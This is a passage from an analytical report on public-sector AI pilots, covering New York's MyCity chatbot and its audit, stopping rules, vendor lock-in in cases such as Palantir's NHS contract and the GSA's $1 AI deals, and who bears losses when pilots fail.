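Even a well-designed trial can hurt people while it runs. When one of Evolv's scanners wrongly flagged a subway rider, an officer was there to clear up the mistake, but nobody from the agency is present when a public chatbot gives a wrong answer, and the person who asked may act on it weeks later. Officials who open a pilot to the public therefore need a way to notice errors and need to decide before the launch under what conditions they would switch the system off.

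### Stopping rules

Medical researchers use stopping rules to decide when to end a trial early. In large drug trials, an independent committee looks at the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping if the drug is harming patients. A public agency running a pilot needs error reports, a threshold for suspending the system, a person with the power to suspend it, and an end date.

User complaints are the easiest error reports to collect, but users can't complain about mistakes they don't recognize. Staff therefore also have to check a random sample of answers against the official rules every week.

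The threshold sets how many errors trigger a suspension. Suppose a benefits agency checks 100 of its chatbot's answers a week and suspends it if six or more are wrong. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would fail this check in about 94% of weeks. One that is wrong 2% of the time would fail in only about 1.5% of weeks, though the chance of at least one needless suspension over a year would be slightly better than even. That seems acceptable if claimants can still phone the agency in the meantime. If the chatbot tells someone to do something illegal or dangerous, staff should withdraw that topic the same day, without waiting for the weekly count.

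The person who can suspend the system should not need permission from the politician who announced it. An end date helps when everyone is busy, because the system shuts off on that date unless somebody signs a renewal and gives reasons. The US federal exemption for pilots requires a limited duration, but not an error threshold or a person to enforce one.

### New York City's chatbot for business owners

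On 16 October 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, released the city's plan for responsible AI and launched the MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions through Microsoft's Azure AI service. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) called the chatbot a pilot and promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. It said the chatbot would expand in the coming months but gave no measure of success or end date.

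The city had a sensible reason to try the chatbot. Matthew Fraser, the chief technology officer, told the city council that more than 70% of calls to 311, the city's information line, need no action from any agency. If a chatbot could answer those callers, staff would have more time for urgent problems. Fraser described small business as a limited first test that "seemed to work out very well", according to citymeetings.nyc's hearing transcript, *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024).

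When asked about testing before the launch, Fraser mentioned a "substantial amount" of work in house and "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and reported how they felt about it (citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024)). Sentiment testing can show that a page is confusing, but not that an answer about employment law is wrong, because the business owners who ask don't already know the law.

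### Advice to break the law

Five months after the launch, reporters at a nonprofit news site tested the chatbot on questions that a landlord or employer might ask. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) includes these examples:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do landlords have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Landlords may not refuse tenants because of their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings |
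| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash |
| Can an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, although tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |

The reporters found similar errors in other languages. The same question could also get different answers. One reporter had once received the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. An official who tested the question once and got the correct answer would have passed it. A business owner had already reported errors to the head of a restaurant association. Nobody knows how many people acted on a wrong answer.

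The city left the chatbot running. Days later, Offenhartz (2024), in the Associated Press report *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, described new errors, including answers that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rodent had nibbled. The second answer included advice to inform the customers.

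### Disclaimers as a response to error

Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but defended testing in public, saying "this is how it's done". The mayor's chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that once gave bad directions. In a statement to Engadget, the technology office called the chatbot a "clearly marked pilot beta product" (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024).

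The first visible change was to the warning. A small note had said that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", beside a claim that it was trained to provide official information. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the new version more prominently called the chatbot a beta product and told users to check its answers against the links and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot told a reporter who asked that it could be used for professional business advice.

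A general disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and they have to check them all. The chatbot often gave no links, and users who have to read the official page anyway save little time. Brennan (2024) made this point to the council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, testimony for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. Brennan also asked who other than Microsoft gained from such an arrangement. The disclaimer may have done some good, since a cautious employer might have called a lawyer before firing anyone.

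Later changes were more specific. By September 2024, the chatbot was supposed to decline questions outside its scope, which would at least prevent the answers most likely to be wrong.

Other cities used similar warnings. Denver's chatbot came with a statement that the city did not assume "any responsibility or liability" for its answers, according to Axios' *Denver launches government info AI-powered chatbot* (2024). The city had spent about a year adjusting the chatbot. Such a statement does not necessarily protect a city in court.

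### Why so few people complained

The department that serves small businesses received 16 questions or complaints about the whole business site in 2024, according to New York City government's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022*. By that September more than 19,000 people had used the chatbot (citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024)). The number of complaints looks reassuring until one works out what it depends on. If *n* people each ask a question, the chatbot gets a fraction *e* wrong, a fraction *d* of the people who receive a wrong answer notice, and a fraction *c* of those complain, the expected number of complaints is

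*n* × *e* × *d* × *c*.

Suppose 10% of 19,000 people got a wrong answer, one in 20 of them noticed, and one in six of those who noticed complained. The city would then receive about 16 complaints for 1,900 wrong answers. These fractions are invented, but nobody knew the real ones, so the city could learn almost nothing about the error rate from 16 complaints.

Fraser gave the council better evidence in September 2024. After the press reports, the office had searched its logs for every instance of the questions in those reports, and found few wrong answers beyond the ones already published (citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024)). That search could show how often known errors recurred, but it could not find errors that journalists had not looked for. At the same hearing, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, said people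 had received inaccurate answers about permits and starting a business as recently as the week before.

### The Comptroller's audit

In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services, using material from 311. That December, City Comptroller Brad Lander published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). The Comptroller is an elected financial watchdog, separate from the state official who audited the city's AI rules. Lander had run for mayor that year, but many of the audit's figures on the chatbot came from the technology office's own records.

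The auditors read the office's reports and user ratings for July and August 2025 and questioned the chatbot themselves. They asked ordinary questions about city procedures, repeated questions that news reports had shown it answering badly, tried inappropriate content and used languages other than English.

Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those two months and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. In one of its reports, the office analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The auditors don't describe the 48 as a random sample, so the failure rate across all questions may have been different.

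In the auditors' tests, the chatbot replied that it had no information on whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful reply to a question about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when they changed the wording to "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors warned that this might put people with learning disabilities, or who speak English as a second language, at a disadvantage. They also said their test results could not be projected to all of the chatbot's answers, so the tests show that it was inconsistent but not how often.

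The technology office disputed the findings in a reply that the New York City Comptroller published with the audit.

| Measure | Technology office | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% of answers, every week | 84.8% to 92.7% of questions asked in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all answers | 71% of ratings |
| Inconsistent answers | None recorded in August 2025 | Several in the auditors' own tests |
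| Testing for faults | Already done, with weekly reviews | A one-page summary of a test in 2023 |

Both feedback figures come from the same 50 or so unhappy users. The office divided that number by the total number of questions, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors divided it by the 70 ratings, which may overstate the problem because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating. Only about 3% of answers received a rating, so neither figure is good evidence of what users thought of the rest.

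The disagreement over accuracy is more serious. To calculate accuracy, the office divided by the number of prompts it had recorded in one category instead of the number of questions people asked, and it left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". The auditors corrected only the divisor, so their range still depends on the office's judgement of which answers were right.

One person could have checked all 2,200 answers. At five minutes each, that would have taken about 183 hours, or roughly half a working week for every week of the two months. The office held weekly reviews, but nothing in the audit suggests that any result would have led it to suspend the chatbot.

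The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. Only the seventh, to make structured attempts to provoke errors, was specifically about the chatbot, and the office said it already did this. The first was to review whether to continue, change or end MyCity as a whole. The office disagreed with the findings behind it but said it would welcome a review under the next administration. Officials also told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, more than two years after the launch.

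### Weighing the thousands of correct answers

The technology office mainly defended the chatbot by saying that it had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers and would improve with use. Both claims are probably true. The office adjusted the chatbot's instructions in April 2024 and moved to newer OpenAI models in May and June. The failures that auditors describe in 2025 are mostly refusals and inconsistent replies, which are less harmful than telling an employer to take workers' tips. Some of the improvement came because the chatbot answered less, since the city appeared to have limited the kinds of questions it would take.

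But little of this improvement required public use. Before the launch, a lawyer could have written 50 questions on tips, rent, cash and dismissal and found in an afternoon what reporters found five months after it. The city could also have upgraded the model during a closed trial. Public use does teach officials how people phrase their questions, which is hard to invent, as the summer camp question shows. But the city could have learned that by collecting questions and having staff approve each reply before it went out.

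The correct answers also have to outweigh the harm from the wrong ones. If a correct answer is worth *b* to the average user, and a wrong one does harm *h*, a chatbot with error rate *e* does more good than harm only when

(1 − *e*) × *b* > *e* × *h*.

If every answer outside the auditors' accuracy range had been wrong, the error rate would be between 7.3% and 15.2%. The chatbot would then do more good than harm only if the average wrong answer did less than about 6 to 13 times as much harm as the average correct answer did good. Answers about trash collection could meet that test, because a correct one saves a few minutes and a wrong one means the trash goes out late. Answers about refusing a tenant could not, because a wrong one puts the landlord at risk of a penalty and denies a home to a tenant who never used the chatbot. Users couldn't avoid the harm by ignoring the wrong answers, because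 they couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

This is more a reason to narrow a chatbot than to have none. New York's youth department has used one with preset answers since 2020, for questions about after-school and family programmes. It averages 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026), while the MyCity chatbot received about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025. A chatbot with preset answers can still match a question to the wrong reply, but staff can read every reply before the public does. It is also much less useful for unusual questions, and the ability to answer those was part of the appeal of generative AI.

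### The shutdown and the cost

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026. On 28 January, at a press conference about a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as something to cut. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen its reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice. A notice on the chatbot's page said that the beta test "has ended" and directed visitors to the city's main website, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* (2026).

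Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup reported that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that its maintenance cost was unclear. The higher figure works out to about $30 for each person who had used the chatbot by September 2024. Brennan could not establish what the city paid Microsoft, because the master agreement between them was not public. The $100 million in the Comptroller's audit is the cost of the whole MyCity portal, which includes a childcare application system that many families use.

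It took a change of mayor to end the pilot, and a city can't rely on that happening. *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (City & State, 2026) reports that City Hall, when asked, did not say whether it had found other uses of AI in the city inappropriate. The planned Office of Algorithmic Accountability would give residents a way to get faults corrected without relying on journalists or elections.

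### Orlando's trial of face recognition

Orlando, Florida, stopped a riskier pilot before it could do much harm. From 2018 the city's police tested Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software, on live video from eight city cameras, aiming to spot wanted people as they walked past. During the trial the software looked only for a few police officers who had volunteered their photographs. The cameras covered some public places, so it could also scan passers-by, but a false match would have identified a passer-by as one of the volunteers instead of a suspect.

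The ACLU made the project widely known in May 2018, and many residents objected. The first agreement expired that June, so the city had to decide whether to continue, and it chose to run a second phase. In July 2019 city administrators and the police told the council they were ending the trial. They said they lacked the resources to finish setting up and testing the system. After about 15 months they still didn't have a reliable video stream from the cameras to the software. Public opposition may have made the decision easier, but it was not the reason they gave.

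Orlando learned that its cameras and network weren't ready for live face recognition, which could have saved it from an expensive contract. A deadline of perhaps three months for getting a working video stream would have shown this a year earlier. The city learned almost nothing about how often the software would misidentify people, the question that mattered most to residents.

Orlando's agreement expired, which forced officials to make a decision, and testing on volunteers limited the risk in the meantime. New York had far more evidence, including logs of real questions and a published list of dangerous answers, but no deadline or threshold that required anyone to act on it. Neither pilot ended because its measured error rate had crossed a preset limit, and neither did the Los Angeles school district's chatbot, which went offline when its vendor ran out of money.

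## How a free pilot becomes a paid contract

When a free pilot ends, the agency has to give up the system or start paying for it. By then its bargaining position has usually weakened, because leaving would also cost money. Economists call this the switching cost, and it largely determines how much the vendor can charge.

### How the cost of leaving grows

Suppose the housing office keeps its letter-sorting program for a year for free, and it works fairly well. The clerks learn its topic labels and quirks, such as a tendency to file complaints about damp under "heating". Clerks hired that year never learn another way to sort letters.

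The office also moves its work and data into the program. The repairs team books visits from the program's queue, a technician connects the program to the tenancy database, and the only record of who wrote about what is in the vendor's format. The vendor has also fixed the faults revealed by a year of real letters, which no rival has seen.

Then somebody has to write the tender, and the easiest way to state the office's needs is to describe the system it already has. The requirements list the vendor's topic labels, a working link to the tenancy database, and a year's experience with letters to a public landlord. Even if nobody intends to favour the vendor, rivals read the document, guess who will win, and decide not to spend three weeks on a bid.

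Some markets have few competing vendors to begin with. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services, many of them familiar with local councils. One described "a very small number of specialist providers" that want to add their own AI to councils' systems and charge for it. Another said councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who take feedback but may not act on it promptly.

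### What the vendor can charge

Let *A* be the current vendor's yearly price, *B* a rival's yearly price for an equally good product, *T* the number of years the buyer is planning for, and *S* the switching cost. A buyer who cares only about money stays while

(*A* − *B*) × *T* < *S*.

The highest price the current vendor can charge without losing the customer is therefore about *B* + *S*/*T*. Suppose the housing office would face these costs:

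| Cost of switching | Amount |
|---|---|
| A day's retraining for 300 staff | £60,000 |
| Exporting and cleaning the old data | £180,000 |
| Rebuilding the links to other systems | £210,000 |
| Paying for both programs for three months | £50,000 |
| Holding a tender and checking the new vendor | £100,000 |
| Total | £600,000 |

If switching vendors would cost an office £600,000, a rival charges £200,000 a year, and the office plans for three years, the current vendor can charge up to £400,000 a year. Over three years, the extra £200,000 a year adds up to the switching cost.

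How far ahead an office plans strongly affects how much extra it would pay to stay with its vendor. An office that extends its contract one year at a time, comparing only the next year's bills, would pay a premium of up to £800,000 before it left. It could face the same choice, and pay the same premium, the year after. A public body that signs a short extension to keep its options open may therefore be in its weakest bargaining position.

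The model also explains why a vendor would run a pilot for free. If the pilot costs the vendor *K* and leads to a contract with probability *w*, the premium *S* covers that cost on average when *w* × *S* > *K*. With a premium of £600,000, a £100,000 pilot that leads to a contract one time in four would bring in an average of £150,000, before counting ordinary profit or the value of a reference customer.

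Real vendors seldom charge the maximum. They don't know the buyer's switching cost exactly, they want to keep their reputation, and a rival may offer to pay for the move. The buyer can also lower *S* in advance. If the trial agreement had required the vendor to return all data in a standard format, saving the £180,000 cost of exporting and cleaning it, the vendor's maximum price would fall to £340,000 a year. This clause is much easier to get before the trial, when the vendor is trying to win the customer.

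### Palantir in England's National Health Service

In March 2020 NHS England, which runs England's health service, urgently needed to know where hospitals were short of beds, ventilators and staff. Palantir's software, Foundry, combined records from many separate systems in a Covid-19 data store. The company charged £1 for the first months. This arrangement became a paid contract, unlike the free software that Palantir gave New Orleans.

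| Date | What NHS England bought | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Emergency work on the data store | £1 |
| December 2020 | Two more years | £23.5 million |
| June 2023 | Preparing to move existing work to a new platform | About £25 million |
| November 2023 | The Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | £330 million |

The December 2020 contract provoked the main legal challenge. In February 2021 the news site openDemocracy sued, with lawyers from the campaign group Foxglove, arguing that a deal reaching beyond the emergency needed a new impact assessment and public consultation. The government settled the following month by promising to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic, but the settlement did not make it easier to stop using Palantir.

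The last contract, for the Federated Data Platform, came from an open competition. The platform links hospital and regional health board records, such as waiting lists and operating theatre schedules. NHS England invited bids in January 2023, and a group led by Palantir won. When bidding opened, health service staff had already used Foundry for almost three years, and some hospitals had tried it for planning operations. Palantir received the June 2023 payment five months before NHS England named the winner. NHS England had a reasonable case for the payment, since live services could not stop during the competition, but Palantir was the only bidder being paid to prepare.

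No one can know whether Palantir would have won without the £1 contract. It is a large company with a mature product and could have won on merit. The model requires the amount the losing bidders would have charged, which the published record doesn't include.

Palantir's NHS contract had a break clause at the end of its first term in early 2027. In June 2026 the government was conducting a full review under growing pressure to use the clause, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reported that MPs had called reliance on the company a weakness. By November, ministers planned to overrule the MPs and doctors who disputed the platform's value and effectiveness (Marsden, 2026, *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*).

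The decision was a compromise. A commentator writing as The Bear (2026), in *Deep Dive*, says the government announced on 16 November that the contract would end in March 2029, although it could have run until 2031. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the health minister James Frith told MPs a new tender would start in late 2027. Foxglove still opposes the deal. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Foxglove's Hegarty (2026) objects that ministers chose to continue for two more years when they could have given notice immediately. If the £330 million were spread evenly over seven years, those two years would cost about £94 million.

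The break clause was hard to use, probably because the search for a replacement had to start long before the break date. Ministers have allowed well over a year, from late 2027 to March 2029, to choose a supplier and move the work. On that timetable, NHS England would have had to start a tender by about the end of 2025, months before news of the review, to have a replacement ready for early 2027. Leaving in 2027 without one would have meant taking software away from hospitals that were using it.

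### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Microsoft made a similar offer to the US government. After a series of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help agencies defend themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company offered government customers a free security upgrade, as Dudley recounts.

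ProPublica investigated Microsoft's free upgrade offer in 2024. The offer moved agencies to a more expensive licence tier for a limited time, and Microsoft's consultants helped install the upgrade. When the free period ended, an agency could pay for the higher tier or remove its new defences and find others. The upgrades in effect locked agencies into higher subscription fees, according to Political Bytes's (2026) summary of the investigation. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had intended this. Microsoft said its only aim was to answer an urgent government request.

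Both accounts could be true. The agencies needed better security and got it quickly, and a salesperson could foresee that the free offer would lead to paid contracts. Security software is also unusually hard to drop, because an official who removes it to save money will be held responsible for any attack that follows. Dudley compares the offer with the government's recent deals for cheap AI, most of which ran for a year, after which the agencies had to find out what came next.

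### A dollar for a year of AI

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates discounts for all federal agencies at once under a programme called OneGov, which it extended to AI companies in August 2025. OpenAI's $1 offer included a year of ChatGPT and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models (GSA, 2025). Within a week, Anthropic had offered two versions of Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google, xAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered even lower prices.

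The prices after the first year appear in GSA's *Buy SI*, a list last updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the agency's new term for AI.)

| Product | First offer | When it ended | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | End of September 2026 | Half off usage, until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | End of October 2026, after an extension | 40% off usage, until January 2029 |
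| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for a year | Still running after two extensions | $0.47 per agency, until February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | Still running | $0.42 per agency, until March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | Still running | $0.25 per agency, until March 2027 |

Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google's deal also included 20% off the list price of its own cloud services. The first extension expired on a Sunday in mid-November, and GSA posted the second two days later. An agency budgeting that autumn could not have known what Gemini would cost in late December.

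Under the new OpenAI and Anthropic deals, agencies pay by the token, a fragment of text slightly shorter than a word on average, instead of paying a dollar for a year's access. There is no minimum order, so an agency that stops using ChatGPT stops paying. But the bill rises with use, and the $1 year encouraged staff to use it more. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that usage across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year.

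Suppose an agency pays half price for usage that would cost $10,000 at list price, so its first monthly bill is $5,000. If usage then grows 20-fold, the monthly bill rises to $100,000 at the same discount. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that consumption pricing makes costs hard to predict, and one from a Forrester analyst that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits.

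Within weeks of the first OneGov deals, Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that they would concentrate power in a few companies and leave the government reliant on them if a system failed or leaked. That worry applies more to a single vendor than to five. An agency that can try ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the same time learns how they compare, and each company knows the agency can easily switch to another. OneGov gave agencies these alternatives, which NHS England never had with Palantir.

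### What the discounts are worth

GSA defends the year of low pricing as a trial. In GSA's release on the OpenAI deal, Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing service, said agencies had wanted "the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". An agency that tries a chatbot for a dollar and finds that nobody uses it avoids a bad contract at almost no cost.

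The release puts OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion comes from AI deals covering roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA doesn't explain the calculation, and the true savings depend on what agencies would otherwise have bought. If an agency would have paid full price for 1,000 licences and instead got 10,000 for a dollar, it saved the price of 1,000. Counting the other 9,000 would overstate the savings, because the agency would never have bought them.

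Half price still saves money for an agency that was going to buy ChatGPT anyway. The 27-month term lets it plan further ahead than the first offer did, and the new deals cover state and local governments, which rarely have the bargaining power to get such terms alone.

### USAi stops being free

The government ran its own free trial through USAi, a platform GSA launched in August 2025 where agencies could try several companies' models in one secure place. Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported that by April 2026 GSA planned to charge for it, and MeriTalk reported that a budget document had already signalled the change. FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reported that at the start of September the price on GSA's website became a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs".

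Agencies therefore pay GSA for running the platform and also cover the AI companies' charges for the models they use. The size of GSA's fee is less clear. According to the platform's site, USAi, the trial had ended and GSA was still setting the rates. The November price list gives no figure.

GSA is only recovering its costs, but its customers face the same choice as any other user whose free trial has ended. GSA argues that the alternative would cost them more. According to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, Ryan Palmer, who leads the technical design of AI at GSA, said the platform spares each agency months of security approvals and a series of separate pilots in which "a lot of government agencies" solve the same problems.

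Another advantage of the platform is that it lowers *S* for any single AI company. Staff who reach every model through one screen have little to relearn if their agency changes supplier, and programmers who connect their software to the platform don't have to rebuild those connections. Leaving USAi itself becomes more expensive, but a government locked in to its own platform at least controls the price.

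### One department's dependence and one switch

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how quickly a cheap trial can become a necessity. It gave staff ChatGPT under OneGov in autumn 2025 and added Claude that December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. On 19 October 2026, with the $1 offer about to expire, it published a notice that it intended to pay Anthropic for continued access, without an open competition.

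HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis, although its staff had already had a rival chatbot for about a year. It described the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which meant that the requirement was to keep the system already in place. In *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She thought the list described fairly general chatbot services, and that avoiding the trouble of a change was "not a normal justification" for skipping a competition. HHS did not answer Alder's questions.

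The award is meant to be temporary. HHS plans a competition for a blanket purchase agreement with several winners, and its offices could order from any of them. If the department holds that competition soon, with requirements that ChatGPT and Gemini can meet, it will have done roughly what a careful buyer should do after a pilot. If it extends the interim award instead, it will in effect have chosen its vendor when it issued the notice.

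The same department has also had to switch. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. HHS cut off its employees' access to Claude the following Monday. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, an employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". A federal court paused the ban on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its own platform and purchasing lists.

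The FDA had already begun moving Elsa, its internal chatbot, from Claude to Google's Gemini. Alder doesn't report what the change cost or whether staff thought the new version was as good. But the move shows that an agency can replace the model behind a tool while keeping the tool's name and purpose. It probably helped that Elsa was the FDA's own application, with the vendor's model as one part of it. Staff who work directly in a vendor's product have to switch to a new tool when the agency changes vendors.

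Politics forced that switch, so it is weak evidence of whether agencies would leave a vendor over price. In a more ordinary example, Denver replaced Flock's licence plate cameras with another company's after its pilot became a political problem. Replacing cameras mostly means installing new equipment, whereas a hospital whose staff plan operations in a vendor's software has far more to change.

### Buying-in

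The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US federal purchases, has long defined "buying-in" as making an offer below expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss after winning. The vendor might recover it by overcharging for changes to the contract or by winning follow-on contracts at inflated prices.

The rule doesn't ban low offers, and the Government Accountability Office, which also hears complaints from losing bidders, has repeatedly held that a company may bid below cost on a fixed-price contract. But the rule requires the contracting officer, who signs for the government, to stop the vendor from recovering the loss later. It recommends agreeing on a price for the whole programme at the outset, through a multi-year contract or fixed-price options.

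That advice would have been useful for the 2025 OneGov offers. An agency accepting ChatGPT for $1 could have asked for second- and third-year prices before giving any employee an account. Instead, agencies were still waiting for a public plan in September 2026, weeks before the offer ended.

The rest of the rule would have helped them less. It tells officers to look for recovered losses in follow-on contracts when they examine the vendor's costs, but agencies buy chatbots as commercial products and compare their prices with the market, so officers normally don't see those costs. The Trump administration also began rewriting the regulation in 2025 and cut much of the older text, so the rule on buying-in may no longer be in the version a buyer's agency follows.

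Buying-in also depends on what the vendor expected, which is hard to prove. An AI company might charge a dollar because it wants a reference customer or because it expects its own costs to fall. The prices that replaced the dollar offers are below list price, so they don't match the "inflated" follow-on contract in the definition. The Microsoft case fits the definition better, because former employees described the later sales as the purpose of the offer.

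A contracting officer who suspects buying-in can protect the agency without proving it. The officer can get the later prices in writing, and can write the tender requirements before the trial begins, when nobody at the agency yet knows the vendor's product. At the end of the trial, the agency can give every bidder the same test cases, error figures and description of its systems that the first vendor gained from the trial. It can also pay for switching vendors from a separate budget, so that a cheaper rival doesn't lose because its bid has to include that cost.

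## Who bears the losses when a pilot fails

A buyer who gets later prices in writing limits only the cost of staying with the vendor. A pilot can also waste money, expose private records or give wrong answers that people act on. The terms agreed at the start usually decide who bears these losses, and in a free trial the vendor often wrote all of them.

### Five kinds of loss

The person who first suffers a loss, the person legally responsible for it and the person who finally pays are often different people. The table gives one case for each kind of loss.

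| Loss | Case | Who suffers first | Who is legally answerable | Who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Los Angeles schools' chatbot, about $3 million | The school district | AllHere, for anything it failed to deliver | Probably local taxpayers, because AllHere went bankrupt |
| Privacy | Streams at the Royal Free, 1.6 million patients | The patients | The hospital trust, as data controller | The patients, who received no compensation |
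| Wrong decisions | New York's MyCity chatbot | Workers and tenants | The employer or landlord who followed the advice | The same workers and tenants, and any business that has to pay a penalty |
| Staff time | Weapons scanners in the subway, 118 false alarms | Police officers and the riders they stopped | Nobody | City taxpayers, through police wages |
| Public trust | Denver's licence plate cameras | Residents and the council, whose refusal did not bring the cameras down | Nobody in law, though the mayor answers to voters | Probably officials with later proposals, such as the replacement cameras, which passed by one vote |

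Vendors and their investors can lose money too, as Sidewalk and the backers of AllHere did. But Sidewalk withdrew from Toronto before it collected anyone's data. Once a system is running, more of the loss falls on people who never agreed to the terms.

### Contract terms that decide who pays

Suppose the housing office's letter-sorting program files a letter about a gas leak under "general enquiries". Nobody reads it for a week, and the tenant's family ends up in hospital. The family sues the office, which settles for £400,000 and then asks the vendor to reimburse it.

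The office first looks for an indemnity from the vendor. AI vendors commonly promise to cover copyright claims over what their models produce, but much less often claims over wrong answers, so the indemnity may not cover the office's losses. Some standard terms also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. US federal agencies generally can't accept such an open-ended promise, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided, but a small town might sign one without noticing.

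Next comes the cap on liability, the most the vendor will pay whatever the loss. If *L* is the loss, *K* the cap and *A* the money the vendor can actually find, including its insurance, the most the office can recover is

min(*L*, *K*, *A*).

Vendors often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under a contract of £200,000 a year, an office that lost £400,000 would recover half. During a free pilot it would recover nothing, because it has paid no fees. The office therefore has the least protection when the program has had little testing on its letters.

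A free trial usually comes "as is", which means the vendor does not promise that the product works or suits the buyer's purpose. If the product fails, the office can't easily claim that the vendor broke a promise. In English law, for instance, a company still can't exclude liability for fraud, or for death or injury caused by its negligence. But the office would have to prove negligence, which takes far longer than showing that a promise was broken. New York and Denver passed the same risk on to residents when they put disclaimers on their chatbots.

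Service levels are measurable promises about performance, and they typically cover uptime and how fast the vendor responds to requests for help. A program that is online 99.9% of the time can meet such a target even if it misfiles every letter about a gas leak. The usual remedy for a missed target is a credit against the next bill, so a customer in a free pilot gets nothing. An office that wants urgent letters caught would have to write its own service level, such as flagging 99 of every 100 urgent letters in a monthly sample.

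The office also needs a right to audit, because it can't prove negligence without logs of what the program did with the letter. A right to end the contract early limits future losses, but it is worth little if the buyer still owes the remaining fees. Some American schools that bought weapons scanners were in this position.

### The patients' claim over Streams

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. Patients whose records went to DeepMind had no contract with the company, so they had to seek compensation through the courts.

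Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), he alleged that the companies obtained patient records under a contract that let them do more than build the Streams app, stored the records before the app was in use, and used them for research and development and to improve their own commercial prospects.

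Prismall sued for misuse of private information. A claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information and an intrusion that is more than trivial. The court then weighs that privacy against the other side's interests. Prismall sought damages only for loss of control over the records, the one harm that every patient might share.

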